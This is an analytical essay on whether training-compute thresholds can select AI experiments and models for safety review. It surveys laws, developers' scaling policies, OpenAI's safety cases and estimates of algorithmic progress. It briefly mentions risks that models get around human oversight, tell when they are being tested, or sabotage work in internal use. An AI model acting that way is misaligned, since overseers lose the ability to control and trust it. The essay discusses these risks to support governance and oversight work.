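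In principle, a reviewer would prefer a direct estimate of risk. Heim and Koessler call such estimates the ideal basis for choosing safeguards once a simpler filter has picked out the models to examine. But they consider the methods too immature to determine that choice, and too laborious to apply to every model. A laboratory with thousands of experiments would also find it too laborious to apply them to each one.

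Parameter count is as easy to obtain as compute, but developers can change it without changing capability much. They can prune a model, removing parameters that contribute little. They can also build a mixture of experts, a model made of many sub-networks that uses only a few of them for each token, so its total parameter count is larger than its effective size.

Compute is easier to use than dollar cost because the same amount of compute can cost very different amounts. Denain and Wu convert FLOP to dollars by working out how many chip-hours a run needs and multiplying by the hourly price. For pre-training, they assume that chips run at 15 to 35 per cent of their rated speed and rent for $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. Across those ranges, a run of 10²³ FLOP costs from $120,000 to $560,000, compared with $70,000 at Heim and Koessler's rate. A dollar cut-off could therefore treat two otherwise identical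 runs differently because one team used its chips less efficiently. A fixed cut-off would also allow more compute over time, as the compute that a dollar buys has doubled about every two years.

Effective compute, which adjusts for better training methods, may track risk more closely than raw compute, but measuring it also requires testing the trained model.

### What a crude measure should trigger

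The measures that are easiest to obtain tend to be the least accurate indicators of risk. Heim and Koessler conclude that a crude measure should trigger only inexpensive, preliminary requirements, while a more accurate one can justify expensive or final decisions. They compare compute thresholds to the US Environmental Protection Agency's assessments of ecological risk. The agency first checks whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level, and carries out a thorough assessment only if it does.

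*The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper from the AI developer Cohere, argues that thresholds work well for low birth weight in babies because clear evidence links the measure directly to harm, and that compute lacks such evidence. This objection is weaker when compute is used only to decide which experiments to examine. A high concentration of a contaminant does not prove damage either, but an agency can use it to decide where an assessment is worthwhile.

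By this standard, compute alone could justify most of the illustrative rule. Logging a run takes almost no effort, and a colleague can read a short plan in minutes. The laboratory could also restrict access to a large model's files during training and lift the restriction if later evaluations find nothing dangerous. Heim and Koessler accept such precautions as long as the developer can drop them if they prove unnecessary. A panel should not cancel an experiment or forbid all use of the resulting model based on compute alone, because those decisions require evidence about what the model can do.

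Reversible duties can still be expensive. If 1,000 chips sit idle for a day while a panel decides, the company wastes $48,000 at $2 per chip-hour. A busy laboratory would usually run other jobs in the meantime, so the delay would mainly affect the researcher waiting for the decision.

### How many runs a threshold would select

Heim and Koessler add that stricter requirements should have higher thresholds. Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI in 2024 suggest that a high threshold on a run's own compute would select very few of a laboratory's runs. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development, of which about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models. The largest of these, GPT-4.5, probably used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, which comes to between 1.2 and 5.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation. Epoch AI puts GPT-4o at 1 to 5 ×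 10²⁵ FLOP, GPT-4o mini at 10²⁴ to 10²⁵, and the video generator Sora Turbo at 10²⁴ to 10²⁶. A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would therefore probably have selected one final run, and a threshold of 10²⁵ two or three.

Some models that OpenAI never released may also have crossed either threshold. Nobody outside the company knows how many runs the other $4.5 billion paid for. At $2 per chip-hour and 30 per cent utilisation, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $19 million, so that money could have paid for at most about 240 of them.

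The real number must have been much lower, since smaller experiments and synthetic data used part of the money. For a rough picture, suppose that half of the $4.5 billion went on training experiments, divided equally among runs of three sizes:

| Size of run (FLOP) | Cost of one run | Runs for $750 million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10²¹ | $1,900 | 400,000 |
| 10²³ | $190,000 | 4,000 |
| 10²⁵ | $19 million | 40 |

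A review of the largest runs would then cover one experiment in 10,000 but a third of the spending on experiments. A panel could examine 40 runs a year carefully. If it also had to examine runs of 10²³ FLOP, it would have about 16 to examine each working day. The division of the budget into three equal parts is invented, but any budget with a substantial share for small runs gives a similar pattern, because a run a hundred times larger costs as much as a hundred small ones. A company of OpenAI's size would need higher cut-offs than the illustrative rule's.

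With cumulative compute, the panel would also receive every fine-tune of GPT-4o, which could mean thousands more plans to read.

The $5 billion estimate is partly guesswork. OpenAI's reported costs included $1 billion for research compute, spread for accounting purposes over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which implies that OpenAI spent $2 billion on it in 2024. If the period was three years, the total rises to $6 billion, and the share of final runs falls from nearly 10 per cent to 8. A more important limitation is that OpenAI was much smaller in 2024. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, including the cost of serving users, compared with about $7 billion in 2024. If individual experiments have grown with the budget, many more of them would now exceed a cut-off chosen in 2024.

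### Disputes about counting

Some critics object that nobody has settled how to count FLOP. Hooker grants that counting operations has an advantage over counting chips, because the number of operations is the same on any hardware. But she argues that laws leave too many details of the count open, which makes it easy to manipulate.

Number formats complicate the counting of operations. Chips can run faster by using shorter, less precise numbers, or whole numbers instead of decimals. The US order applied the same threshold to all of these operations, although less precise arithmetic often makes a model worse. The European Union's AI Act refers only to floating-point operations, so a developer might argue that whole-number operations don't count. Sparse models raise a similar problem because some training methods set part of the parameters to zero, temporarily or permanently, which lowers the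 theoretical count even though the model may perform just as well.

Cohere also points out that it is unclear how to count compute for systems built from several models. Adding up the compute of all the parts may exaggerate the risk, while counting each part separately may miss what the parts can do together. Cohere thinks this problem can be overcome, and asks for clearer rules on counting.

Heim and Koessler agree that there is no standard method for counting training compute, but argue that the exact details are not critical because the compute of the largest runs grows about fourfold a year. The width of the tiers also limits the effect of counting errors. If the runs in the middle tier are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, overestimating their compute by a factor of two would move 15 per cent of them up to full review, and overestimating it by a factor of ten would move half.

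If a mixture-of-experts model uses a tenth of its parameters for each token and the researcher puts all of them into the formula 6ND, the result is ten times too high. The reply therefore works for number formats and small omissions, but a laboratory still has to say which parameters to count. This is far easier for a laboratory than for a legislature, because the laboratory needs only one convention for its own staff. An error that affects every run equally is also harmless, since the laboratory can adjust the cut-offs to match.

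Laboratories also need a convention for counting the compute of abandoned runs. Denain and Wu mention failed jobs among the costs of research. If a run crashes and the team restarts from scratch, the earlier operations added nothing to the final model and should not count towards its cumulative compute. If the team resumes from a saved copy, they should count. The saved copy of an abandoned run is also a working model that someone could steal, so the laboratory should keep its compute on record even after the project ends.

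### The California report on compute alone

*The California Report*, which a group of academics wrote at the governor's request, concludes that lawmakers should not use training compute on its own. If they use it at all, it may work best as an initial filter to find, with little effort, developers or models worth a closer look. The report considers compute perhaps the best of the measures based on cost, and says there are fairly authoritative ways to measure it. Some people who commented publicly on a draft called compute thresholds necessary and others wanted a firmer rejection, but all acknowledged serious flaws.

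One of the report's criticisms, that different kinds of model need very different amounts of compute, applies fully inside a laboratory. Heim and Koessler note that specialised biological tools generally take about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models. That difference spans a whole tier, so a biology team could do the most advanced work in its field without going before the panel. Another criticism is that synthetic data and distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's answers, complicate the accounting. A laboratory at least knows which of its models produced the data, but it still has to decide whether to count the larger model's compute in the smaller one's total.

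The report warns that thresholds may need very frequent updates, which are much easier for a company to make than for a government. The report also urges lawmakers to make sure they can replace the measure itself. Lawmakers may need months to change a threshold, while a laboratory can change both the threshold and the measure in an afternoon. A laboratory can also test a new threshold on last year's log before adopting it, by counting how many experiments would have gone to review and checking whether any that caused trouble would have been missed.

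## Who already uses compute to decide on scrutiny?

Governments use training compute to decide what to scrutinise, and several AI developers used to. The United States set a compute threshold by executive order in 2023, and the European Union, California and New York have since written thresholds into law. Three leading developers, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, once planned to retest their models each time compute had grown by a certain factor. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that regards AI far smarter than people as a threat to human survival, has proposed a treaty that would ban training above a threshold. Nearly all of these rules are about models rather than experiments. Under most of them, compute determines who must report, test or explain something, and what is too dangerous is left to be decided later.

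### Thresholds in law

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required companies to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if it was trained primarily on biological sequences. Companies had to report the training they were doing or planning, how they protected the model from theft, and what they found when they tested it for dangerous abilities. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

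The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that the model will reach it. It then has to evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, secure the model and report serious incidents. A developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission can designate a model that falls below it.

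California's SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act) and New York's RAISE Act both set a training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Their heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

| Rule | Threshold | What counts towards it | What it triggers | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ operations | Training of the model, with no detailed counting rule | Reports to the government on training plans, security and test results | Rescinded January 2025 |
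| The same order, biological models | 10²³ operations | The same, if the data are primarily biological sequences | The same reports | Rescinded January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | All training before release, and the generation of synthetic data | Notification, evaluation, risk reduction, security and incident reports | Duties apply since August 2025 |
| European Commission guidelines on modified models | One third of the original model's training compute | The modification's own compute | Whoever modified the model takes on a provider's duties for the change | Published July 2025; guidance only |
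| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Original training plus later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes | A public report at release and incident reports; for large developers, also a safety framework and summaries of risk from internal use | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | Close to California's rule | A safety framework and prompt incident reports from large developers | Takes effect January 2027 |
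| MIRI's proposed treaty | 10²², 10²⁴, and 10²³ for post-training | Each training run; post-training has its own limit | Monitoring above 10²²; a ban above the other two | Proposal only |

The European and Californian rules use cumulative compute, so a developer cannot reset the count by splitting a run in two or fine-tuning a large model. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer can estimate compute from the number of chips, their running time and their utilisation, or from the model's design, which for an ordinary language model gives the usual 6ND formula. The Commission accepts an error of up to 30 per cent. A laboratory could adopt these counting rules almost unchanged and avoid some arguments about what to include in the total.

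A laboratory that used the Commission's one-third rule for modified models to find dangerous fine-tunes would miss nearly all of them. A third of the 30-billion-parameter model's compute is 3.6 × 10²² FLOP, enough to fine-tune it on 200 billion tokens, so the fine-tune on ten million tokens falls short by a factor of 20,000. Apart from one small robotics model, the fine-tunes that Heim and Koessler surveyed all fell well short of a third too. Reinforcement learning might change this. In the chess experiments by Shen and colleagues, the best amount of it rose as high as 47 per cent of the compute used for everything else. The Commission wanted the rule to settle who is legally responsible for a modified model, and ignoring small changes makes sense for that purpose.

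### What the laws ask about experiments

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, but the duty to notify can still start before training ends. Developers who sign the EU's code of practice also agree to run lighter evaluations at trigger points throughout a model's life, including during training. They can base those points on training compute, but the code also lists time, stage of development and the access that users or the model have as options.

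Under SB 53, a company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training a model on which it intends to use more than 10²⁶ operations. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. Williams and Freund describe these as quarterly reports in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The summaries cover some of the harm an experiment could do before release, but each one covers the whole company, and the state has no say over individual runs.

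In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to carry out Biden's order. It would have required companies to report every quarter whether they planned a training run above 10²⁶ operations in the next six months. The rule never took effect, but it was the closest American law came to covering individual runs. Even this rule would have produced very few reports, since probably only one of OpenAI's final runs exceeded that threshold in 2024.

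The legal thresholds have nevertheless entered company procedures. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit the new laws. The framework takes its scope from the definitions in California's act and the AI Act. OpenAI applies the process to released covered models, and in some cases to models used internally, where the danger is that a model might get around human oversight. The thresholds of 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ therefore determine which models go through part of the company's own risk assessment. But OpenAI calls its older Preparedness Framework, which sorts models by what they can do, the foundation of its approach.

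Several recent proposals in Washington use companies' finances to decide which ones to regulate. The Frontier Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, would base audits and assessments on a company's revenue and resources, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Anthropic has also drafted a bill. The law firm Baker Botts, in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), traces it to a framework limited to companies that build very large models and have yearly AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion. Congress had passed neither bill by the start of December, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, found it unclear what the new Democratic majorities would do about AI. Revenue is a reasonable way to exempt small companies, but it can't be used to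 rank experiments within one company, because the company's revenue is the same for all of them.

### Retesting at every doubling, or every sixfold rise

Developers' own triggers are closer to a rule for experiments, because some apply while a model is still in training. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI-testing nonprofit METR, found that policies typically called for evaluations during training as well as before and after release.

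Anthropic had the most detailed rule. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, required a comprehensive assessment of any model "notably more capable" than the last model assessed this way. A model met this standard if its performance on automated tests in risky fields had improved by at least as much as a fourfold increase in effective compute would bring, or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated since the last assessment. Other models needed no further testing unless the officer in charge of the policy decided otherwise.

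The second condition measures post-training in calendar time because Anthropic had no metric that could estimate the effect of post-training more precisely. Compute would not have worked, because a fine-tune would have to use three times as much compute as the base model's entire training to make the cumulative total four times as large, and fine-tunes normally use much less than that. Under Anthropic's rule, a laboratory could run hundreds of fine-tunes over several months without any of them prompting a comprehensive assessment.

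Two provisions in the same version applied directly to training runs. If a model needed stronger security than Anthropic had in place, the company would pause any pre-training run once the new model reached the same level of effective compute. If a model fell just short of a dangerous capability, the officer could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase. Both rules used compute to control a run, but only after an evaluation of an earlier model had raised concerns.

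In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. OpenAI's 2023 framework had the shortest interval, with evaluations at least every time effective compute doubled. *OpenAI preparedness framework*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that testers would first fine-tune the model to bring out its dangerous abilities.

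How much the interval between tests matters depends on how fast abilities appear. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, an early commentary, preferred OpenAI's doubling to Anthropic's fourfold rule. It cited research by Olsson and colleagues finding that in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute. Something else might change a model's risk over a threefold increase or less. During a fivefold increase, a developer who tests at every doubling will test at least twice, and one who tests at every fourfold increase will test at least once. One who waits for a sixfold increase might test just before the ability starts to appear and not again until it is complete. The fourfold rule could likewise miss a change that takes only a threefold increase. In-context learning is only one ability and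 isn't dangerous in itself, so the example is weak evidence of how suddenly dangerous abilities emerge. A late test would still find the ability, but by then staff might have been using the model for months.

How many months depends on the pace of progress. To illustrate a normal year, Anthropic's current policy supposes three times as much compute and three times as much efficiency, which makes effective compute nine times as large. At that pace the three triggers would work out as follows:

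| Developer | Increase in effective compute | Time between evaluations | Additional trigger | What the developer uses now |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Twofold | 3.8 months | A major advance in methods | Capability levels, and safety reviews between stages |
| Anthropic, 2023 to early 2026 | Fourfold | 7.6 months | Three months of fine-tuning, later six | A report every three to six months, and extra analyses of much more capable models |
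| Google DeepMind, 2024 | Sixfold | 9.8 months | Three months of fine-tuning | From the 2025 version, new capabilities or a material gain in performance |

Anthropic and Google DeepMind would therefore usually have reached the time limit before the compute trigger. The compute rule was mostly there to catch an unusually large jump in compute.

### What became of the triggers

None of the three survives in its original form. Anthropic loosened its own in stages. The first version of its policy required an assessment after three months, an interval later extended to six. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round three days late. It said the extra days had improved the tests, and that the three-month limit had pushed teams to test often when they should have tested more thoroughly. The first version also required a "buffer", a margin showing that a model would remain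 safe after a sixfold increase in scale. Anthropic dropped this requirement because nobody could predict capabilities confidently enough to establish a buffer.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* removed the fourfold trigger in February 2026. Version 3.4 (2026), in effect since July, calls for a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all released models and some internal ones. Between reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than any whose risks it has already analysed publicly. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or of automating AI research. The policy sets no numerical threshold for "significantly".

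Anthropic gave no specific reason in the changelog for removing the fourfold trigger. It described version 3.0 there as a comprehensive rewrite and referred readers to the announcement, where it said it wanted to keep what had worked, improve what hadn't and make its decisions more transparent (Anthropic, 2026). Williams and Freund report two main arguments for the rewrite, neither of which is about compute. Anthropic thought it would fall behind less careful rivals if it alone stopped to put safeguards in place. It also thought the old policy had given it a reason not to admit that a model had reached a dangerous level, since admitting this would have led to expensive safeguards or a pause. Anthropic does say in the policy that the field is moving too fast for anyone to specify in advance which evaluations will matter, and a trigger set at a fixed multiple of compute fits badly with that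 view.

The change made some delays harder to identify. Under the old rule, Anthropic could notice that it was three days late and say so. It can still be late with a Risk Report, but it would be hard to show that it was late in judging a model significantly more capable. However, the new policy covers risks from internal use that a fixed multiple might have missed.

Version 3.4 still uses effective compute to measure progress. Anthropic will consider AI research dangerously automated if, among other conditions, progress doubles in speed. If effective compute normally increases ninefold in a year, a year at double speed would bring two such increases, or 81-fold growth. This condition applies to the whole company's progress, and no single experiment could trigger it.

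OpenAI moved to capability levels earlier, and its *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes two. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and needs adequate safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability could create new routes to severe harm, and needs safeguards during development too. The revised framework covers systems with a plausible chance of reaching either level, regardless of how much compute they use.

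### OpenAI's safety cases for training runs

The closest thing to a public rule for reviewing experiments is an OpenAI proposal that doesn't use compute. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, each document would be a safety case like those used in aviation and nuclear power, a complete argument from evidence that a system is acceptably safe. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and doubts that such arguments can yet be as rigorous for AI as they are in those industries.

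Whether a run needs a safety case depends on the kind of training and the model's frontier status, and the requirement mentions no amount of FLOP. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and not the use of models inside or outside the company. A brief reinforcement learning run on a frontier model would need a safety case even if its own compute put it in the lowest tier of the illustrative rule, while an enormous pre-training run would not.

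The documents would cover how the developer keeps faulty tasks out of the training data, whether the model can tell that it is being tested, how well the environment contains it, and who gets an alert if it misbehaves. Several senior managers would review each case, and any of them could veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The managers responsible for the run would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. This is far too much work for thousands of experiments. It suits a company that expects a handful of frontier runs at a time, and a laboratory would still need a quicker way to sort the rest.

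"Frontier" is a vague basis for a veto. OpenAI had used a more precise test the month before to decide which work must be monitored. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the monitoring requirement covered all reinforcement learning and evaluations involving tools, for models "of Sol capability or higher". Sol is one of OpenAI's own models, so the rule compares each model with one the staff already know. A laboratory can do this for reinforcement learning because it can test the base model beforehand, so compute loses its main advantage. This probably best explains why OpenAI could do without a compute threshold at this stage, although the company has not said so.

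Run size did affect the order of work. While OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold in August 2026, it continued with smaller ones to see how the models behaved and whether the safeguards worked. Working in this order doesn't require a threshold, only a sensible preference for making mistakes on a small run first.

By November OpenAI had begun to use safety cases. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. The reviewers ask whether the protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access, and training compute can't measure access.

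### A return to a single number?

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers agree on common thresholds, and show that they have adequate safeguards before building systems that exceed them. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that the company wants to set these thresholds using perplexity and other evaluations. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 7.6 means that predicting the next token is, on average, as uncertain as choosing among 7.6 equally likely tokens. Under the corrected scaling law, a training run of 10²³ FLOP would reach roughly that perplexity, and a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would reach about 6.8.

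OpenAI has thus chosen the second link in Heim and Koessler's chain instead of the first. A threshold on perplexity would account for better training methods, which a threshold on compute does not. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss the gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Outsiders also can't check the figures OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code. Comparability would hardly matter within one laboratory, which can test all its models on the same text. Missing the gains from reasoning would matter just as much there, and reviewers would have to rely on a forecast of the perplexity until the run was well under way.

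Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published proposals for legislation on the same day, including mandatory risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Authorities could block training if a model's capabilities passed certain limits without matching progress on safeguards. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) adds that Anthropic has already begun assessing the risks of its own internal training. So the two companies now agree that some runs need an assessment before release is considered, and both want capability to be central to it.

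### MIRI's proposed ban

MIRI's proposed treaty would use compute much more strictly, by banning anyone from training a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would be legal, but governments would have to declare it and an international body would monitor it. Post-training would have a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP, because developers could otherwise keep improving the large models they already had.

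The treaty would leave Hugging Face's standard design test alone and require monitoring for the 30-billion-parameter run. It would prohibit pre-training the largest Olmo 3 model, an open model well behind the best commercial ones, because that run is just over the limit. The small fine-tune would be far below the post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP. That limit would allow a developer to fine-tune the 30-billion-parameter model on about 560 billion tokens, nearly as many as were used in its pre-training.

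MIRI's rule is the closest of these to the illustrative tiers, because it applies to training runs, starts low and requires action before a run begins. It also goes against Heim and Koessler's advice that a crude measure should trigger only requirements that impose little burden or can be reversed. The argument for going further is that countries which distrust each other need a limit that inspectors can verify from chips and electricity, without having to agree on what a model can do. Banning many harmless runs may also seem justified if the danger is human extinction. A company's review panel has neither reason to ban a run on compute alone. It can examine the base model, question the researcher and approve a large but harmless run the same day.

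## Can a model trained with little compute be dangerous?

A compute threshold works only if the models below it are fairly safe. Better training methods weaken that assumption, because they let a small run produce abilities that used to require a large one. Specialised models weaken it too, since a model that designs proteins or chemicals may never need a large run. A laboratory can allow for better methods by adjusting its thresholds from time to time. Specialised models are harder to cover, because a threshold low enough to catch them would also catch thousands of harmless tests.

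### How fast the required compute falls

The compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls over time. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, although some of the fall comes from better data. If training a model with a given ability takes 10²⁵ FLOP today and the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, it will take 10²⁵ / rᵗ FLOP after t years. After two years, that is 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP if r is 3 and 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP if r is 6. Published estimates of r span a much wider range than 3 to 6, partly because researchers have measured different things.

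Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, measured loss. They found that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, so r is about 3. They collected 231 models with known losses on standard texts and fitted them to a scaling law like that of Hoffmann and colleagues. Their version replaces the actual numbers of parameters and tokens with effective numbers that grow with the date:

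N_eff = N × e^(p(Y − Y₀))

D_eff = D × e^(q(Y − Y₀))

Y is the year of publication and Y₀ is a reference year. The constants p and q are the rates at which better methods increase the effective number of parameters and the effective amount of data, so a newer model is treated as if it were larger and had been trained on more text. Because compute is proportional to N × D, p + q is the growth rate of effective compute. The halving time is plausibly between 5 and 14 months, which puts r between 1.8 and 5.3. The estimate covers only pre-training.

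Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used test scores. Most tests become too easy within a few years, so the team first placed 179 models and 38 tests on a common scale, where a model's score depends on the gap between its capability and the test's difficulty. They then assumed that capability rises with the logarithm of compute:

capability = k × ln C + b

Here k is the return on extra compute and b is the quality of the methods. The team estimated k by comparing models within three families of Meta's Llama, because models in one family share the same data and methods. The average k was 0.168. The value of b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models of each date. A developer with unchanged methods would have needed about 6 times as much compute, or e^(0.297/0.168), to match one year's gain.

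This result depends heavily on k, which was estimated from only twelve models. The Llama 2 family alone gives a factor of 4, and Llama 3.1 alone gives 20. The team's overall range is 1 to 50.

The highest estimate comes from MIRI, an institute that wants to ban large training runs. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model's ability falls. For each of a dozen levels on an index of test scores, the researcher found the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line to their compute over time. The median line falls 16-fold a year, and a weighted average of the lines falls 57-fold.

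Matching an existing ability is easier than reaching it first, because later developers know that it is possible and can train on a stronger model's answers. The MIRI figures also include gains from post-training, and the scores they use for reasoning models partly reflect more inference compute.

Some of the fall in compute also comes from comparing later models with wasteful early ones. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* acknowledges that xAI's Grok 3 was the first model in the data to reach one of the levels, and that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with roughly a tenth of the compute, a difference too large to be explained by a week's progress in methods. Individual trend lines, some of them drawn through two models, fall by between 2-fold and 30,000-fold a year. A critic in the comments blamed the result on Grok 3 and one of the Llama models. When the researcher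 left both out, the average annual fall dropped to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. The critic withdrew that objection but still thought the method unreliable. They disagreed less about the forecast. The researcher expected a 20-fold fall over the following year, with an 80 per cent chance of a fall between 2-fold and 200-fold, and the critic forecast a fall of about 13-fold for one level.

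Two of Alibaba's models give some support to the higher estimates. Qwen3-30B-A3B was trained with about a tenth of the compute used for Qwen2.5-72B, released seven and a half months earlier, and did better on tests. At that rate, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls about 40-fold a year. The newer model's advantage comes partly from reasoning at length before it answers, but the two base models also performed about equally.

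| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly factor | Compute after two years for an ability that took 10²⁵ FLOP | Time until the ability takes less than 10²³ FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Loss, pre-training only | 3 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 4.2 years |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Test scores of the most capable models | 6 | 2.8 × 10²³ | 2.6 years |
| MIRI, median | Catching up with earlier models | 16 | 3.9 × 10²² | 1.7 years |
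| MIRI, weighted average | Catching up with earlier models | 60 | 2.8 × 10²¹ | 1.1 years |

The last column shows when a run could have the ability and still avoid full review under the illustrative rule. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* compares the published estimates, whose error bars run from 1.1 to 300, and gives a best guess of 10-fold a year, with a likely range of 2 to 50. At 10-fold a year, the compute needed for the ability would fall below the cut-off for full review in two years. A laboratory that set its cut-offs in 2024 and never updated them would now be logging or skimming some runs that it once thought needed a panel's review.

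### Why the smallest runs gain least

These rates come mostly from large models, and they probably overstate the benefit of better methods for small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares modern transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the LSTM, an older design. At about 10¹⁵ FLOP, all the improvements the researchers tested gave a combined gain of only about eightfold over the LSTM. Epoch AI reports that the transformer's own advantage in these experiments grew from 6-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶, and that extending the trend to 10²³ gives more than 20,000-fold.

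That last figure is a large and uncertain extrapolation, since none of the experiments used more than 10¹⁸ FLOP. If it is even roughly right, much of what looks like steady invention came from two changes whose benefits grew as developers built bigger models: the switch to transformers, and the better division of compute between parameters and data that Hoffmann and colleagues found. At 2023 compute levels, the switch to transformers alone accounts for 72 per cent of the measured gain on a logarithmic scale.

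In their 2024 paper, Ho and colleagues warned against reading too much into their own trend. The trend implies that methods became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2014 and 2023, but they never observed a saving that large between actual models. They also found no compelling evidence that extremely small models can match much larger ones, now or later. If methods improved 60-fold a year, a run the size of one of Baniecki and colleagues' tiny data-mixture tests (7.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP) would match today's 10²⁵-FLOP models in four years, and nobody has seen anything like that. For general-purpose models, the lowest tier of the illustrative rule should therefore stay safe for a good while, but runs in the middle tier deserve more attention as methods improve.

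Better data could change this, because it may help small models as much as large ones. Epoch AI suspects that data account for most of the recent gains in efficiency. If efficiency grew 10-fold a year, it would have risen about a millionfold in the nearly six years between OpenAI's GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, and the designs of the two models don't differ enough to explain that. Developers have also spent billions of dollars selecting, cleaning and generating text. A reviewer who sees an unusually well-chosen dataset in a plan should therefore expect a more capable model than they would from the FLOP alone.

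Hooker gives examples of the combined effect of these improvements. Llama 3 8B easily outperforms Falcon 180B, which has over 20 times as many parameters. This is a better example than most of her comparisons because the smaller model also used less compute. Training Falcon on 3.5 trillion tokens took 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about five times Llama's 7.2 × 10²³. A compute rule would rank the weaker model as riskier, though both would go to full review anyway. Hooker also cites a public leaderboard on which the best scores among models of up to 13 billion parameters rose from 39 to 77 per cent in two years. Some of that rise must come from longer training, since a limit on parameters does not limit compute.

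### Effective compute

Effective compute is an attempt to correct for better methods. It multiplies training compute C by a factor G, the gain in efficiency since a reference date:

effective compute = G × C

A threshold based on effective compute would not need lowering as methods improved, but Heim and Koessler warn that effective compute is much harder to measure than raw compute.

G is hard to measure because it compares a run that took place with one that nobody carried out. A laboratory can estimate it by training several small models with its old methods, fitting a scaling law to them, and calculating how much compute those methods would have needed to match the new model's loss. Suppose the old methods follow the corrected scaling law of Besiroglu and colleagues, and a run of 10²³ FLOP with new methods reaches a loss of 1.96. The old methods would have reached only 2.03 with that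 compute and needed 10²⁴ FLOP to reach 1.96. So G is 10, and the run's effective compute is 10²⁴ FLOP.

Small errors in the loss change G a lot. The law fitted to the smaller Hoffmann models mispredicted the larger models' losses by about 0.03 on average. With an error of that size, G could be anywhere from about 3 to nearly 40. The loss must also be measured on the same text every time, and it doesn't capture whatever post-training adds.

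The answer also depends on the level of performance the researcher picks, as Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out for models that classify images. Better methods seem to matter little if the level is easy, because early models could reach it with a little more compute, but they seem to explain nearly everything if the level is hard, because early models might have needed almost unlimited compute. A reviewer who cares about one dangerous ability would therefore need a value of G measured for that ability rather than one measured on general text.

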